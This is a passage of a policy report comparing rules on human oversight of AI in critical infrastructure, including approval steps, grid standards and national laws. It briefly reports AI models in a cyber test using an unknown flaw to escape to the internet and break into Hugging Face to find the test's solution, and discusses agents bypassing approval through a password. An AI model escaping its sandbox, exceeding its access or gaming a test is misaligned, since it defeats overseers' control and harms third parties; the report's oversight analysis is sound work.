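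For decisions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest requiring several AI agents to agree before any of them acts. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest also requiring human approval. Agreement helps only if the agents make different mistakes. Copies of one model might agree on the same wrong answer, which could make the operator less inclined to check it.

The agencies also acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, but they set no response time. Their broadest recommendation is that companies use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would avoid the problem. Taken literally, this would rule out a language-model agent that isolates pumps, even with human approval, and it is hard to reconcile with the agencies' detailed advice on approving high-impact actions. The most workable reading is that companies should begin with low-risk tasks and require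 approval for anything more serious. The agencies do recommend expanding an agent's autonomy in stages and reducing it after failures.

That summer, during an OpenAI test of cyberattack skills with the usual safeguards off, AI models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's solution. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded on 24 July that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence, and repeated that companies need approval points for riskier actions and ways to halt and reverse them.

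An approval step protects the pumps only if the agent cannot get around it. The May guidance recommends regularly testing whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including human approval. The water company could check whether its tool has a password that would let it isolate a controller without the operator's consent. If it does, the approval step works only as long as the tool doesn't use that password.

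### US federal policy

The Department of Homeland Security published the first US framework specifically for AI in critical infrastructure in November 2024. It advised operators to include "appropriate human involvement" in consequential decisions that could harm infrastructure, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Adoption was voluntary, and the department let companies decide what involvement was appropriate.

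Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, said that the framework would endure and that all 23 members of the advisory board behind it supported its practices, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) thought the framework's recommendations might become an industry standard. But the board was created under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump rescinded on his first day in office in January 2025, and the framework is now mainly of historical interest.

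Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for faster cyber defence. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that speed up the protection of civilian federal systems, expand programmes for AI-enabled defensive tools, and make security tools easier to obtain for operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities. Where appropriate, those tools may include the most capable AI models.

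The order contains nothing about human oversight, approval or override, and it does not tell anyone to let these tools act without approval. A small waterworks could therefore receive a powerful tool through a federal programme that is not required to check who will supervise it at night. CISA could add such a requirement itself, based on its own guidance.

The order binds federal agencies, not private companies or local utilities. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA planned to carry out the order partly through binding directives, including requirements on managing software flaws. On 10 June, CISA (2026) announced a directive that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly, but it does not address who approves an AI's actions.

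A separate presidential memorandum of 5 June does require national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That requirement does not apply to water companies. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the June order relies on existing funds, so it is unclear how the government will pay for expanded tools and services for states and local authorities. If money is short, a utility may get the software without the staff to oversee it.

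### California and Montana

California came closest to requiring human approval by law. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 833, would have applied to state agencies that use AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. McNerney argued that the lack of a standard approach to oversight had led to inconsistent practices, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The state Senate passed the bill in June 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB833*, 2025).

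SB 833 never became law. An Assembly committee held it back on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), and the two-year legislative session has since ended. Its text still shows how hard it is to write a rule on human oversight of AI.

The final version would have required a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve "any plan or action", trivial or dangerous, before the AI carried it out. If the water company's tool searched the logs 20 times for each alert, its operator would have to approve about 1,040 searches a month as well as 52 proposals to isolate pumps. The evidence on approval fatigue suggests that the operator would soon approve everything.

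The bill also had a broad exception. If the staff responsible for oversight decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the AI system, the agency could review the AI's actions periodically instead. The bill did not specify how often, or what counted as disruptive. An earlier version had limited the exception to existing systems that an immediate pause would destabilise. The final version could have let an agency replace approval with occasional review even for irreversible actions. A better rule would have required approval only for harmful or irreversible actions and made exceptions harder to get.

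Cost was another difficulty. An analysis from the California Legislature reports that CAL FIRE, the state's fire service, already used human oversight for its AI tools but could not estimate the cost. The analysis put the possible cost in the hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, depending on staffing.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits government restrictions on the private use of computers. It also requires those who let AI control critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. This requirement is general enough that a company could write a policy with strong human oversight or very little, and the Act sets no response time.

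### Power-grid rules

The operators of North America's high-voltage grid follow much stricter rules than its water companies. An industry body called NERC writes reliability standards, which become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. These standards settle some questions that the AI guidance leaves open, although they were not written for AI.

NERC's transmission operations standard, TOP-001, applies to transmission operators, the organisations that run parts of the grid. Each must act to keep its area reliable or instruct others to act. Those who receive an instruction must follow it unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. This gives the control room clear authority in an emergency, whereas an operator at the water company may have to wait for a manager to answer the phone.

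NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. An AI can therefore recommend disconnecting a line, but a person has to give the instruction. Another standard requires certified staff in the control-room positions that make such decisions. However, automatic devices disconnect faulty lines in a fraction of a second, using settings engineers chose in advance. The grid has relied on such pre-authorised actions for decades.

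TOP-001 also sets a time limit. Exceeding some grid limits could cause a widespread blackout, so the grid may remain beyond each of them only for a set time, which cannot be longer than 30 minutes. An operator who took 12 minutes to review an AI's advice would have at most 18 left to correct the problem. The time limit applies to the state of the grid, so the company can decide how much of the work to automate. A water company could similarly limit how long pressure at the hospital may stay too low.

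NERC's cybersecurity standards are closer to the situation in the 02:10 alert. For the more important grid systems, companies must have a way to disable a vendor's active remote session, but the rule does not specify whether a person or a machine should decide to do so.

### South Korea, the United Kingdom and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the closest counterpart to the EU's law. It sets rules for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights and are used in energy supply, drinking water production, nuclear facilities or transport. Companies that provide such AI must arrange for people to manage and supervise it, prepare a risk management plan and, as far as is technically possible, explain the AI's results.

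The Act does not list an overseer's powers in as much detail as Article 14 does. Its duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so a water company that only uses a vendor's security tool might have none. The entry on drinking water refers to production, so it could also exclude pumps that distribute treated water. The government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines, which makes the law's early effect hard to judge.

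The United Kingdom has binding security rules for infrastructure companies but only voluntary guidance on human oversight of their AI. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, operators of essential services, including large water suppliers, must take appropriate and proportionate security measures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The regulations do not mention people who oversee AI. The government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls for developers and operators to build in the means for human oversight and to make outputs easy for people to assess.

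China also places binding duties on operators of "critical information infrastructure". Its 2021 regulations require them to set up a dedicated security team and assess their risks every year. Since November 2025, they have also had to report significant cyber incidents within an hour. These rules make someone answerable quickly, but they do not require that person to be able to stop or reverse an AI's action. Since January 2026, China's Cybersecurity Law has included a statement of state support for using AI in cyber defence.

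### The instruments compared

Most deadlines in these instruments are for reporting an incident or completing government tasks. Only the grid standards limit how long a dangerous condition may last.

| Instrument | Binding? | Systems covered | What the overseer must be able to do | Time requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners' guidance on AI in OT, 2025 | No | AI in OT | Take part in critical decisions, check outputs, return to control without AI | None |
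| Australian Signals Directorate and partners' guidance on AI agents, 2026 | No | AI agents, mainly in IT | Approve high-impact actions first; interrupt and reverse | None |
| US Homeland Security framework, 2024 | No | AI in critical infrastructure | Have "appropriate" involvement in consequential decisions | None |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | On federal agencies only | Government systems and access to defensive tools | Nothing specified | Deadlines for agencies' tasks only |
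| California's SB 833 | No, not enacted | AI that state agencies use to run infrastructure | Monitor in real time; approve every action or review periodically | Approval before action; no limit on how long it takes |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act, 2025 | Yes | AI that controls critical infrastructure | Nothing specified; the company needs a risk policy | None |
| NERC reliability standards | Yes | The high-voltage grid, with or without AI | Act or instruct others to act; disable vendors' remote sessions | At most 30 minutes beyond the most critical grid limits |
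| EU AI Act | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for infrastructure | High-risk AI | Understand, interpret, disregard, override, reverse and stop | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | High-impact AI, including some in energy and water | Manage and supervise the AI | None |
| UK security regulations, 2018 | Yes | Networks of essential services | Nothing specific to AI | Report within 72 hours |
| China's infrastructure security and reporting rules | Yes | Critical information infrastructure | Nothing specific to AI | Report within one hour |
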